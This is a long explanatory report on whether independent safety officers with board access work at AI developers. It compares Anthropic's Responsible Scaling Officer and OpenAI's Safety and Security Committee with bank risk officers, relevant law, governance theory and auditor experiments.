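# Independent safety officers with board access at AI developers: the evidence on whether they work

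## What the role is and how its effectiveness can be judged

A safety officer is a named person inside a company whose job is to assess and challenge its handling of serious hazards. Banks have a similar role, the chief risk officer (CRO), who oversees a bank's risks. Among AI developers, Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, who carries out its policy on dangerous capabilities. At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, can halt releases. Some people want every AI developer to appoint a safety officer with direct board access, meaning a right to report to and meet the board of directors, or one of its committees, without management's permission or editing. Most of the evidence on whether such officers change what companies do, and whether anyone is safer as a result, comes from industries other than AI.

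The case for the role rests on the board's limited access to information. A board can replace the chief executive, but its outside directors work part-time and see little of the company's daily business. They depend on what the executives tell them, as Schuett (2023) points out in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, and executives may pass on what they think the board wants to hear. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, because the board (the principal) has the legal duty to oversee risk while the executives (its agents) do the work and hold the information. At an AI developer, the executives who decide on a release also control most of what the board learns about its risks. During training, the people who build a model often run the safety tests on it too, and because they want to ship it, they may play down a worrying result without noticing. The result then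 passes through a research lead, a head of product and a chief executive, and the warning can be softened or lost along the way, which is called filtering, even if everyone acts in good faith.

The safety officer's role differs from several similar ones. A safety research lead builds safeguards, and so has a personal stake in whether they are judged to work. The members of a board safety committee are directors, who can question only what reaches them. Outside evaluators such as METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous capabilities, have more distance from the company. But Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, notes that outside auditors may lack context, that companies may not want to show them sensitive work, and that an audit usually covers a single point in time. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement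 an internal audit function*, found that outside evaluators' work concentrated on narrow technical questions, with little sign that anyone checks a developer's governance or its compliance with its own safety framework. A whistleblower channel carries a warning only when an employee decides to risk sending one. A safety officer looks for problems all year from inside the company, but the role's weak point is that the company pays the officer's salary.

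### The three lines model

Most large companies use the three lines model to decide where such a person sits. The model divides risk work among those who take risks, those who advise and challenge them, and auditors who check both for the board. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the auditors' professional body, published a version in 2013 and revised it in 2020. A further revision followed in July 2026 and appears among the IIA's *Statements of Position*. It keeps the core structure, according to Mims (2026) in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*.

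Suppose a developer wants to release a model that is unusually good at finding security holes in software. The research lead and the head of product are in the first line, which trains and tests the model, adds safeguards and is responsible for any remaining risk. The safety officer is in the second line, which provides expertise and challenges the first line's decisions. The officer might notice that the testers gave the model only one attempt at each hacking task, when a real attacker would let it try hundreds of times, and tell the head of product that the results do not support a release.

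The third line is internal audit, which sits inside the company and reports to the board on whether risk controls work. Its staff would check whether the officer saw all the results, whether the tests matched the written policy, and whether anyone changed a threshold the week before launch. They would not judge whether the model itself is safe. In Schuett's description, the chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust that account.

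A safety officer who approves releases is making management decisions, and so takes on part of the first line's job. If the board later asks whether a release was sound, the officer will be assessing their own decision. The IIA's 2020 position paper prevents this conflict for internal auditors, who make no management decisions and give no assurance on any activity they run or recently ran. Second-line roles, according to the paper, are "never fully independent from management", whatever their reporting lines (who appoints, pays, instructs and can dismiss them), because their advice feeds into management's decisions. Having one officer both approve and check releases may still be the best a small developer can manage if few of its people understand the tests, but its board would then need somebody else to check the approvals.

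In practice, companies often don't keep the lines separate. In a survey reported in the IIA's *New research highlights increased synergy between internal audit and risk management*, about 32% of internal audit leaders had at least some second-line involvement. The governance commentator Norman Marks argues in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function* that the 2026 definition of the second line is so wide that information security and finance sit in two lines at once. He also doubts that the model changes any decision a board makes. Schuett relays an older complaint that with several layers of checkers, nobody is really in charge. These are fair criticisms of the model as a plan for a whole company, but it is still useful for the narrower purpose of spotting when a person is reporting to the board on their own decision.

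### Five features of independence

Two developers can mean quite different things when they say their safety officer "reports to the board." How independent the officer actually is depends on five features.

| Feature | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment and dismissal | The chief executive hires the officer and can dismiss them at will | Both steps need the board's consent |
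| Access to the board | The officer supplies material for the chief executive's report and attends on invitation | The officer writes a separate report and regularly meets directors with no executive in the room |
| Information and staff | The officer reads summaries that the product teams prepare | The officer can open raw test results, question any employee, and call on staff and computing power to repeat a test |
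| Authority | Management can ignore the officer's advice without giving a reason | The officer can halt a release, and only the board can overrule the halt |
| Pay and legal protection | The officer's bonus grows with product launches, and nothing protects the officer after a dispute | The board sets the officer's pay without regard to launches, and the contract covers legal costs and retaliation |

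At banks, the board or its risk committee should approve the appointment and dismissal of the chief risk officer and any other change to the post, according to *Corporate Governance Principles for Banks* (2023), a summary of international guidance from the Bank for International Settlements. Approving gives the board less control than choosing, since a chief executive can still put forward an agreeable candidate. Approval of other changes matters because management can effectively remove an officer by shrinking the job. The IIA goes further for the head of internal audit and has the board do the hiring and firing itself.

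The same IIA paper provides for private sessions between the board and the head of internal audit, without management present. It does not provide for such sessions with second-line officers, though it recognizes that a chief risk officer may report directly to the board. In a private session, an officer can describe a risk to the board without also speaking to the chief executive, who may decide the officer's pay rises.

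Gomez and colleagues sort the information an auditor might see into four kinds: structural (policies, organisation charts), procedural (internal reports, control designs), operational (staff interviews, incident records) and technical (test results, logs, code). A safety officer who gets only the structural and procedural kinds can confirm that a testing policy exists but will struggle to find out whether anyone followed it. The officer also may not realise what is missing. Schuett cites earlier research in which second-line staff did not always recognise that they saw only what the first line chose to show them. However, each additional person with access to a model's technical details adds to the security risk. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can choose to follow, says that people with risk duties should have computing power as well as staff,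 money and information. Without computing power, an officer cannot rerun a test and has to take the first line's word for the result.

Escalation is a form of authority between advice and a veto, in which a disagreement between the officer and management goes to the board before the release goes ahead. Stop authority is the power to halt a release, a training run or an operation outright. More authority is not always better, because an officer with the power to halt helps make decisions that they also have to check. This conflict is milder than for an officer who must approve releases, because an officer who can only stop them does not have to sign off on those that go ahead, and so has less reason to defend them afterwards.

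Pay can undermine the other four features even when everyone follows the rules. If most of an officer's wealth is in company shares, a delayed launch may cost the officer money. The BIS summary calls for banks to build measures against conflicts of interest into their pay structures but does not specify them. On legal protection, the EU Code lists freedom from retaliation, including demotion and bad evaluations, among the signs of a healthy risk culture. Its wording covers people who take information to the authorities, but not an officer who has only annoyed the chief executive in a board meeting. Officers also need protection from being blamed for failures they lacked the power or resources to prevent. This risk is greater when the officer's position is weaker on the other features.

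The value of each of the five features depends on the others. A right to meet the board privately is of little use to an officer who expects to be fired for using it, and stop authority is of little use to one who never sees the test results. A company could also meet every condition in the right-hand column and still have an officer who defers to management. Schuett warns that senior managers often find informal ways to influence internal auditors, who have stronger formal protection than most safety officers are likely to get.

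### Three levels of effectiveness

Schuett considers the three lines model effective to the degree that it helps a company reduce its risks to an acceptable level, keep managers and directors aware of the main risks, and comply with the rules. Compliance is a poor test of a safety officer, since a company can obey weak rules and still be dangerous. A more useful scale is based on what the officer's warning achieves. The lowest level is that the warning reaches the board intact, the next is that the decision changes, and the highest is that harm falls.

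In the example of the hacking tests, success would mean that the directors read the officer's objection in the officer's own words, the board delayed the release until the testers had done the job properly, and fewer criminals used the model to hack into hospitals. Each step can fail even if the earlier ones succeed. Directors can read a warning and release the model anyway. A delay protects nobody if the hazard was never real, or if a competitor releases an equally capable model the same month. The officer can also change a decision without the board hearing about it, because a head of product who knows that the officer could go to the board may quietly rerun the tests. The number of warnings an officer sends to the board is therefore a poor measure of success, since an officer who sends none may be very effective or entirely useless.

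An officer's effect on harm matters most but is the hardest to measure, because serious accidents are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer without a safety officer has a 2% chance of a serious accident in any year, and that a good officer halves it. A researcher would need about 2,300 company-years of records with officers, and as many without, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there were no difference. Ten companies in each group would take about 230 years to produce those records. A researcher could count near misses and minor incidents instead, but a good officer probably uncovers more of those, so the safer company may look worse.

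Prevented accidents also can't be observed. If an officer halts a release, nobody finds out what the model would have done, so nobody can tell from the record whether the halt saved lives or was unnecessary.

Comparisons between companies are subject to selection effects. Careful companies are also the ones that appoint strong officers, and they might have had fewer accidents without them. Other companies appoint an officer because they have just had a disaster or because a regulator insists, which can bias the comparison the other way. A correlation between strong officers and better or worse results therefore cannot, on its own, show what the officers contributed. Assigning officers to companies at random would solve the problem, but Schuett considers such trials infeasible for changes to an organisation, and adds that companies apply the three lines model so differently that they are hard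 to compare in any case. In 2022 Schuett could find no high-quality study of whether the model reduces risk. The model's popularity is weak evidence that it works, since companies could be using it out of habit, and the scandals and crises at companies that used it are weak evidence against it, since those companies could have implemented it poorly.

The remaining evidence is indirect, and each kind has limits. Theory can explain why an officer with certain incentives would speak up or keep quiet, but not how often real officers do either. Experiments can remove selection effects by randomly assigning people to different reporting arrangements, though participants seldom risk their careers. Bank statistics cover many companies over many years, but they mostly track financial losses, and selection effects are pervasive. Accident investigators can trace how people handled a single warning,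 using documents and testimony unavailable to statisticians. Because they investigate only where something went wrong, they cannot say how often the same arrangement worked elsewhere. When regulators inspect officer roles that the law requires, they learn whether companies provide the time, staff and access, but rarely whether harm fell. Cases of officers who lost their jobs or took the blame show how the role can fail, but not how often, because an officer whose advice management quietly accepts seldom makes the news. The record at AI developers is the most directly relevant, but it is short, and the companies wrote much of it. Evidence from elsewhere may not transfer well because AI developers, as Schuett observes, are unusually centred on research, and the risks from a general-purpose technology are broader than those from most products.

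## What AI developers' own documents and the law provide

Anthropic's safety officer shares the final decision on risk with the chief executive. OpenAI has no officer with comparable power and relies on its Safety and Security Committee instead. Neither company's published safety policy gives a safety officer the right to meet the board without management present, and no law in the European Union, California or New York requires companies to grant that right.

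### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks, and promised in it to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). It also committed to pause development if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and made its commitments to delay depend on what competitors do, but it kept the officer. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the latest on December 2.

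Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) approves relevant decisions to develop or release models, checks major contracts against the policy, and makes sure the work has enough resources. The officer also handles reports of violations, interprets unclear parts of the policy, and proposes changes to it with the chief executive. The board approves those changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside management that elects most of Anthropic's directors.

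The RSO's main decisions concern Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. In each one, the company assesses how dangerous its models are and whether the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic's specialists write the draft, and other employees look for gaps and weak arguments in it. The draft and their comments then go to the chief executive and the RSO, who together make the final decision on whether the assessment is good enough and on any resulting plans to develop or release models. After approving a report, they must promptly send the board and the Trust their decision, the report and the employees' comments.

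The board therefore usually hears about a decision after management has made it. But sending the comments makes filtering harder, because an engineer's objection can reach the directors even if the chief executive and the RSO both rejected it.

The board and the Trust must approve a report themselves if Anthropic relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that its models add little to the danger that other companies' models already create. Extra scrutiny makes sense because every developer could use this argument to justify a release that none would defend on its own. The policy does not specify who decides whether Anthropic has relied on the argument heavily enough to require this approval. The chief executive and the RSO would probably judge this first, because they see the report before the board does.

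These steps apply to Risk Reports, not to every release. If Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis of the new model's risks, but the policy does not require anyone to send that analysis to the board. Anthropic does promise the Trust regular briefings on training, test results and safeguards.

Anthropic employees can anonymously report suspected breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) or to an executive outside the RSO's chain of command. Anthropic updates the board every quarter on all such reports, substantiated or not, and tells the board promptly if a substantiated report involves a material safety risk. When a complaint is about the RSO, at least one recipient must be a board member. The policy has no matching rule for complaints about the chief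 executive.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, became its Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024. He took over from Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, who was chief technology officer. Both therefore combined the post with a senior job in building the models.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust and Anthropic's board

The Trust affects how independent the RSO can be because it chooses most of the directors who receive the officer's reports. Its trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, and it holds a special class of stock that carries some voting rights but no share of the profits. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its public share sale, states that this stock lets the Trust elect and remove a majority of the board. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the majority is four of the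 seven directors.

The Trust has five seats. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) listed four trustees in October 2026: Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist. The fifth seat fell vacant in August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Such moves can weaken oversight if trustees come to see management as a future employer.

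Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the Trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Its members may therefore struggle to judge a technical dispute between the RSO and the chief executive. However, since April 2026 the Trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic's choice of reviewers needs the Trust's approval, according to Anthropic's (2026) list of policy changes. The reviewers can have no financial interest in the company, and together they see almost the whole text. They receive it within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment publicly, so their opinion also tends to arrive after the decision.

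The Trust has little direct power over releases. Unless a report relies heavily on marginal risk, the trustees would have to persuade or replace the directors they elected to influence a release. A company set up by the founders holds 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the three directors whom the Trust does not choose. All the co-founders belong to that company at the outset, so Kaplan helps control the election of three of the directors who are supposed to oversee the RSO. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees, acting together, to overrule the Trust.

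The board also has a safety and risk committee. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the prospectus describes the committee as helping to oversee the safety and security of models. The Responsible Scaling Policy does not mention the committee, so it does not require the RSO to report to the committee or give the committee power to approve a release. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit requirement for Anthropic to defer to the board on such decisions.

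### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's counterpart to Anthropic's policy, a Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI staff assesses the risks of a new model and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates then decides whether the model is safe enough to release, and the group has no veto.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can veto a release. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial operations into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a public mission alongside profit, controlled by the non-profit OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose the change in return for written conditions. The foundation can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company, and the SSC remains a committee of the foundation. Under those conditions,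 the SSC can order changes to safety measures or halt a release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. Management therefore can't limit the committee's power by setting lenient thresholds.

Under the Delaware conditions, the commercial company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when they deal with safety and security. The SSC's chair must sit on the foundation's board but not the company's. The chair can attend all the company's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, is the chair.

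OpenAI also had a year to appoint at least two foundation directors who did not sit on the company's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI, joined the foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. Many of the other foundation directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that for people in that position "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

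### How independent the officer and the committee are

The two arrangements have different strengths. The ratings below cover only what the companies have published. The SSC is rated as a whole, although its members are directors, not officers.

| Feature | Anthropic's RSO | OpenAI's SSC |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment and dismissal | Unclear: the policy has no rule on who appoints or dismisses the officer | Fairly strong: the members are foundation directors, whom the company's management cannot simply dismiss |
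| Access to the board | Mixed: full reports reach the board, but the officer sends them jointly with the chief executive | Strong: the members are directors themselves |
| Information and staff | Strong: the officer reviews the whole assessment and oversees resources | Mixed: the committee can demand information, but it depends on management to produce it |
| Authority | Strong on approval, with no procedure for disputes | Strong: the committee can halt a release on its own |
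| Pay and legal protection | Weak: the officer is a co-founder, and the policy has no rule on the officer's pay | Unclear: the conditions protect the chair from divided loyalty more than they do the other members |

If Anthropic's chief executive wants to release the model with the weak hacking tests and the RSO refuses to approve it, the refusal ought to stop the release. But the chief executive could appoint a different RSO, who might approve it. Nothing in the policy prevents this or requires anyone to tell the board about the first officer's refusal, so the directors might hear only about the approval. Sharma asks how Anthropic would resolve such disagreements, and recommends that companies record who overrode a pause, and why, before the release goes ahead. Sharma also recommends that the finance chief calculate the cost of a 90-day delay before anyone approves a launch, because the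 power to stop a release is of little use if using it would cause a financial crisis.

Kaplan is also chief science officer, which creates a conflict of interest that better wording could not remove. A chief science officer shares responsibility for the research that produces the models, so Kaplan is in the first line as well as the second. The dual role has some advantages, since someone who knows how the models work is hard to mislead about them, and a chief executive may find a co-founder harder to push aside than a hired compliance manager. But co-founders usually have much of their wealth in the company's shares. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, according to Kahn, so even a 1% stake would have been worth nearly $10 billion. Anthropic is large enough to make safety officer a full-time job.

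The weak point at OpenAI is the information that reaches its Safety and Security Committee (SSC). Under the Preparedness Framework, the SSC can review decisions and require reports, but those reports come from the company's leadership. If Altman rejects an adviser's recommendation, the adviser has no stated right to take it to Kolter. The committee can ask for the rejected advice, but it would first have to suspect that it exists. An officer with direct board access would be most useful here, because the committee already has the power to act on a warning.

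Anthropic's arrangement is also easier for the company to change than OpenAI's. Anthropic has revised its policy eight times since 2023, and its board can revise it again at any time. OpenAI made its commitments about the SSC to two state attorneys general, and would have to answer to them if it weakened the committee. Outsiders can see very little of how either arrangement works. Aprill told Stokel-Walker that companies do not have to publish much about their governance.

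### Other developers

Most other developers have published less about who checks their decisions. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework left approval of safety plans to internal councils. Microsoft's framework from the same month gives final decisions to executive officers or their delegates, and places the process under the company's ordinary internal audit and board oversight. Meta relies on review by senior managers. In its August 2025 framework, xAI stated only that it intends to designate "risk owners", people responsible for reducing particular risks. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, has a Frontier AI Governance Board made up of managers rather than company directors, including its chief responsible AI officer, head of technology risk and general counsel.

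SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, compared twelve such frameworks in December 2025. It gave each framework a percentage score on each of 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. The median score on the criterion for an executive risk officer was 0%, so at least seven of the twelve companies scored 0%. Anthropic scored 75%. On internal audit, seven of the twelve scored 0%.

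SaferAI scored companies' documents rather than their conduct, so a company would score zero if its framework never mentioned its powerful safety officer, and could score high for an officer whom everyone ignores. A high score does not show that an officer is independent either, since Anthropic earned its 75% while its RSO was also chief science officer.

Anthropic's score is out of date too, because the company has published five new versions of its policy since. The April 2026 version strengthened oversight by giving the Trust its role in outside reviews. The July version restricted access to complete Risk Reports. Anthropic previously had to share them with all staff who held regular security clearance. It now has to share them with at least 200 people, while the others see a version with a few parts removed. The company says some of the information is too sensitive to circulate widely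 as the workforce grows. That is a real concern, but the change leaves fewer employees able to check management's reasoning and notice if the RSO and the chief executive have overlooked something.

### What the law requires

The European Union's Code of Practice comes closest to requiring an independent safety officer. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks to society, and companies that sign the Code can use it to show that they comply. Commitment 8 of the Code covers who inside the company is responsible for managing these risks and closely follows the three lines model.

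A company meets the main part of the commitment if it divides responsibility for risk among four roles. A board committee or another independent body oversees risk management. The executives who run research and product development are responsible for the risks they create. At least one other senior executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors their work and must have no responsibility for research or product development. Someone such as a head of internal audit tells the board whether the whole system is adequate. Smaller companies can use simpler arrangements, and a large one can try to show that a different structure works as well.

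Under that division, a chief science officer could not be the executive who monitors risk. Anthropic signed the Code in 2025, so it may have given the monitoring job to someone other than Kaplan. The company covers its legal duties in separate documents, and Anthropic (2026) lists a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside the Responsible Scaling Policy. The Code provides for an auditor to report to the board but does not give the chief risk officer a right to do so without management's permission.

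OpenAI, Google and Microsoft also signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains Commitment 8, and Meta refused to sign. A developer that does not sign must still comply with the AI Act, but it need not appoint a monitoring executive if it can satisfy the regulator another way.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, does not require a safety officer. Its strictest duties apply to developers that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework that describes the internal governance practices they use to ensure it is followed. A company with a safety officer who has little power could meet that duty by describing the role accurately.

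The law does more to get warnings to directors. Large developers must give employees who work on serious safety risks an anonymous way to report dangers and breaches of the law. At least once a quarter, the company must share those reports and its responses with its officers and directors, but it does not have to share a report with an officer or director whom the report accuses of wrongdoing. Anthropic also updates its board quarterly, but those updates cover breaches of its own policy.

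SB 53 also protects these employees from retaliation. Its definition of them fits a safety officer well, because it covers people whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious incidents. Unlike the EU Code's passage on retaliation, the law covers warnings to a superior as well as to the authorities. An employee who wins a lawsuit over retaliation can recover legal fees. But the protection applies only if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public. An officer who tells the board that a test was badly designed but cannot show such a danger might not qualify.

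The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, went further by requiring each large developer's safety protocol to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance. That wording would still have allowed a developer to designate its chief executive or head of research, and it did not require the person to be independent or to have access to the board. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law, and it takes effect in January 2027.

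### Proposals for internal audit

Some researchers think AI developers should start with internal audit. Schuett argued in 2023 that auditors could find risk controls that do not work and give directors a more accurate picture of the company's risks. Auditors could also receive reports from whistleblowers. That would let Anthropic employees take a complaint about a decision to someone who had no part in approving it.

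Anthropic already does some of what an internal audit team would do. It promises regular internal reviews of how it carries out its Responsible Scaling Policy, and about once a year it commissions an outside firm to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The outside review does not assess whether the decisions were sound. The policy does not specify who conducts the internal reviews or whether the board sees the results. An internal audit team could examine the Responsible Scaling Officer's approvals throughout the year and report its findings directly to the board. At OpenAI, such a team could give the Safety and Security Committee information that does not depend on the executives whose decisions the committee reviews.

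Gomez and colleagues describe four choices a developer would face when setting up such a team: what it audits, whether its members are employees or outsiders, how often it audits, and how much sensitive information it sees. Each choice involves trade-offs. Employees depend on the company for their careers, while outsiders need time to learn how it works. A company can use both, but must then decide who is responsible for the conclusions. If audits are annual, a developer could train and release a model between them, while continuous auditing takes up more of the researchers' time.

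Schuett concedes that internal audit slows a company down and that senior managers may sway the auditors. The benefits also depend on whether individual auditors can recognise bad practices. This last problem may be the hardest for an AI developer to solve. An auditor with a background in finance can confirm that the hacking tests took place on the right date and that the right people signed the results. But only an auditor who knows how attackers use these models would notice that one attempt per task was far too few, and many people with that knowledge already work for the teams under audit.

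## Theory and experiments on reporting to a board

A safety officer who notices that the hacking tests were too weak still has to decide whether to tell the board. Direct board access stops managers from softening the warning, but the officer may soften it instead. Economists have modelled why a supervisor would do this. Accounting researchers have run experiments in which some internal auditors report to management and others to the audit committee, the directors who oversee a company's accounts and auditors. The results are mixed, and in one of the larger experiments the auditors gave the audit committee a milder picture than they gave management.

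### Why an officer might keep quiet

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985 working paper, published in a journal in 1986) models a supervisor who can collude with the person under supervision. A principal owns an operation, an agent does the work, and a supervisor watches the agent. The principal sees only the output, which depends on the agent's effort and on how easy the conditions are. The supervisor sometimes finds proof of the conditions, and can hide that proof but not fake it. If the supervisor hides proof that conditions are easy, the agent can do little work and blame the conditions, so the agent can offer the supervisor a share of the gain for staying silent. The model assumes that the two can make such a deal and that both will keep it.

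The principal can prevent the agent from buying the supervisor's silence by paying the supervisor at least as much for damaging proof as the agent would pay to hide it. That makes supervision more expensive. Tirole argues that coalitions between supervisors and agents can greatly reduce both supervisors' effort and the information passed up a hierarchy.

At an AI developer, the safety officer is the supervisor between the board and management. Management can encourage the officer to keep quiet with a promotion, a bigger team or a pleasant working life, without offering a bribe. The model predicts that the officer will be candid only if speaking up leaves them at least as well off as keeping quiet. If the officer has a large stake in the company, no plausible salary from the board would outweigh the gain from a successful launch, so it would be cheaper for the board to appoint someone without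 such a stake.

It also matters whether others can verify what the officer reports. *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies* (Kessler, 2000) models a supervisor who monitors the agent's effort rather than the conditions. In the model, the possibility of collusion doesn't raise the principal's costs if the supervisor's report is "hard" information, meaning evidence that others can verify. A log that shows one attempt per hacking task is hard information, but an officer's judgement that the safeguards are flimsy is not, and directors can't easily tell whether the officer has toned it down. Many of the most important judgements about AI risk can't be verified in this way either, so the officer's incentives matter more than they would if the job consisted of checking logs.

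### Who really decides

Even a candid officer may have little influence. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority (the right to decide) from real authority (effective control over decisions). In their model, a superior and a subordinate can each put effort into learning which of several projects is best. Some projects are so bad that nobody would choose one without information. The superior makes the choice if informed, and otherwise approves what an informed subordinate recommends, as long as their interests overlap enough. If the superior becomes informed with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*, the subordinate effectively decides with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*.

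Suppose directors understand a release well enough to judge it themselves 10% of the time, while management does so 90% of the time. Management effectively decides whenever it understands the release and the directors don't, which is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time, even if the board has the formal right to make every decision. If a safety officer's reports give directors enough usable information to raise their figure to 50%, management's share falls to 45%, even if the officer has no veto.

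Aghion and Tirole identify overload, urgency and having several superiors as conditions that give subordinates more real authority. Overload and urgency are often present at AI developers, where directors may have only a few days to read a long technical report before a launch. A safety officer who answers to both the chief executive and the board may also have more freedom than one with a single boss, because each superior can leave the checking to the other. That freedom helps a good officer, but it also makes a lazy one harder to notice.

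Close control also has a drawback in the model, because a subordinate who expects to be overruled has less reason to gather information. A research lead may put less work into testing if the board regularly prefers the officer's judgement to theirs, and an officer may stop looking for problems if the board regularly overrules their objections.

### What a chief executive tells a strict board

In *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2005; journal version 2007), Adams and Ferreira examine what a chief executive tells the board. They assume that the board both advises and monitors, and that the chief executive has private information and dislikes losing control. Sharing the information brings better advice, but a better-informed board also interferes more. An independent board monitors more closely, so the chief executive risks more by being open with it. If the board is independent enough, the chief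 executive tells it less, and shareholders may do better with a friendlier board.

A safety officer with direct access makes the board less dependent on what the chief executive chooses to share. But the chief executive can respond by limiting what the officer sees, and researchers may stop writing down their doubts if they know the officer repeats everything to a strict board. The theory therefore supports combining board access with a right to open raw test results and question staff.

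The model assumes that a chief executive's only reason to share information with the board is to get its advice. That assumption fits AI developers poorly, because outside directors who can't judge a hacking test have little advice to give about it. A chief executive may therefore have no reason to share the results, even with a friendly board. If so, the case for an independent source of information is stronger than the model suggests.

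Adams and Ferreira also consider companies with two boards, one that advises and one that monitors. The split lets a chief executive speak openly to the advisers without giving the monitors more reason to interfere. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee looks a little like a separate monitoring board, but its chair receives the same information as the company's directors. Anything Altman tells those directors when seeking their advice can therefore reach the committee that can halt a release.

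### A worked example of filtering

An example with invented numbers helps show the effect of a lost warning. Suppose that 10% of new models have a serious flaw, and that a safety officer's tests flag 80% of the flawed models and, by mistake, 10% of the sound ones. Out of 10,000 models, 1,000 are flawed and 9,000 are sound. The tests flag 800 of the flawed models, miss 200, and mistakenly flag 900 sound ones.

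If every warning reaches the board, the board hears nothing about 200 flawed models and 8,100 sound ones, so the chance that a model without a warning is flawed is 200 ÷ 8,300, or 2.4%. If managers instead pass on only a quarter of the officer's warnings, whether or not the model is flawed, they block 600 of the 800 correct warnings and 675 of the 900 false alarms, and the board hears nothing about those models either. If the officer reports directly but withholds half of the warnings, the board misses 400 correct warnings and 450 false alarms.

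| Arrangement | Flawed models, no warning | Sound models, no warning | Chance of a flaw when the board hears nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every warning gets through | 200 | 8,100 | 200 ÷ 8,300 = 2.4% |
| Managers pass on a quarter | 200 + 600 = 800 | 8,100 + 675 = 8,775 | 800 ÷ 9,575 = 8.4% |
| The officer reports directly but withholds half | 200 + 400 = 600 | 8,100 + 450 = 8,550 | 600 ÷ 9,150 = 6.6% |

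More generally, if a share *t* of the warnings reaches the board, the chance that a model has a flaw when the board hears no warning is 0.1 × (1 − 0.8*t*) ÷ (1 − 0.17*t*), where 0.17 is the share of all models that the tests flag. If no warnings reach the board (*t* = 0), the chance stays at the original 10%. The managers in the example therefore remove most of what the board could have learned from hearing no warning. Direct access restores some of that information, but only to the extent that the officer is candid. An officer who withheld more than three-quarters of the warnings would leave the board worse informed than the managers did.

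Direct access can also make a board too confident. Directors who believe that their officer tells them everything will take silence to mean a 2.4% risk, when the risk with the half-candid officer is actually 6.6%. They might have been more careful with information that came through management.

Keeping both routes open would help. If managers still passed on a quarter of the warnings, independently of the officer's choices, the chance of a flaw when the board hears nothing would fall to 5.6%. The gain would probably be smaller, because managers most want to block the same warnings that an officer is most afraid to send.

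Filtering can be useful, because a research lead who understands the tests may recognise a false alarm and save the directors from wasting a meeting on it. If managers removed all 900 false alarms and nothing else, every warning the board received would be correct, and the chance of a flaw when it received no warning would be 2.2%. But the board can't tell whether managers are removing only false alarms or real warnings too.

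A board can make it harder for a safety officer to withhold concerns by requiring the officer to give a written opinion on every release. Without that rule, directors can't distinguish an officer who has no concerns from one who is keeping them quiet. The rule would force an officer who is hiding concerns to write something false or evasive, which an auditor might later find.

### Do auditors tell the board more?

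*Internal audit reporting lines, fraud risk decomposition, and assessments of fraud risk* (Norman, Rose and Rose, 2010) describes an experiment that tested whether people are more candid with a board. In it, 172 experienced internal auditors assessed fraud risk, which varied in level, and reported either to management or to the audit committee. Contrary to the usual argument for reporting to a board, auditors gave the committee lower risk ratings than they gave management, and they felt more personally threatened when they reported a high risk to the committee.

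A plausible explanation is that warning the board has bigger consequences for the auditor. A manager who hears about a fraud risk may fix it quietly, while directors may call in outside investigators, question the chief executive and ask the auditor why nobody noticed sooner. The auditor must then keep working with the people the warning embarrassed.

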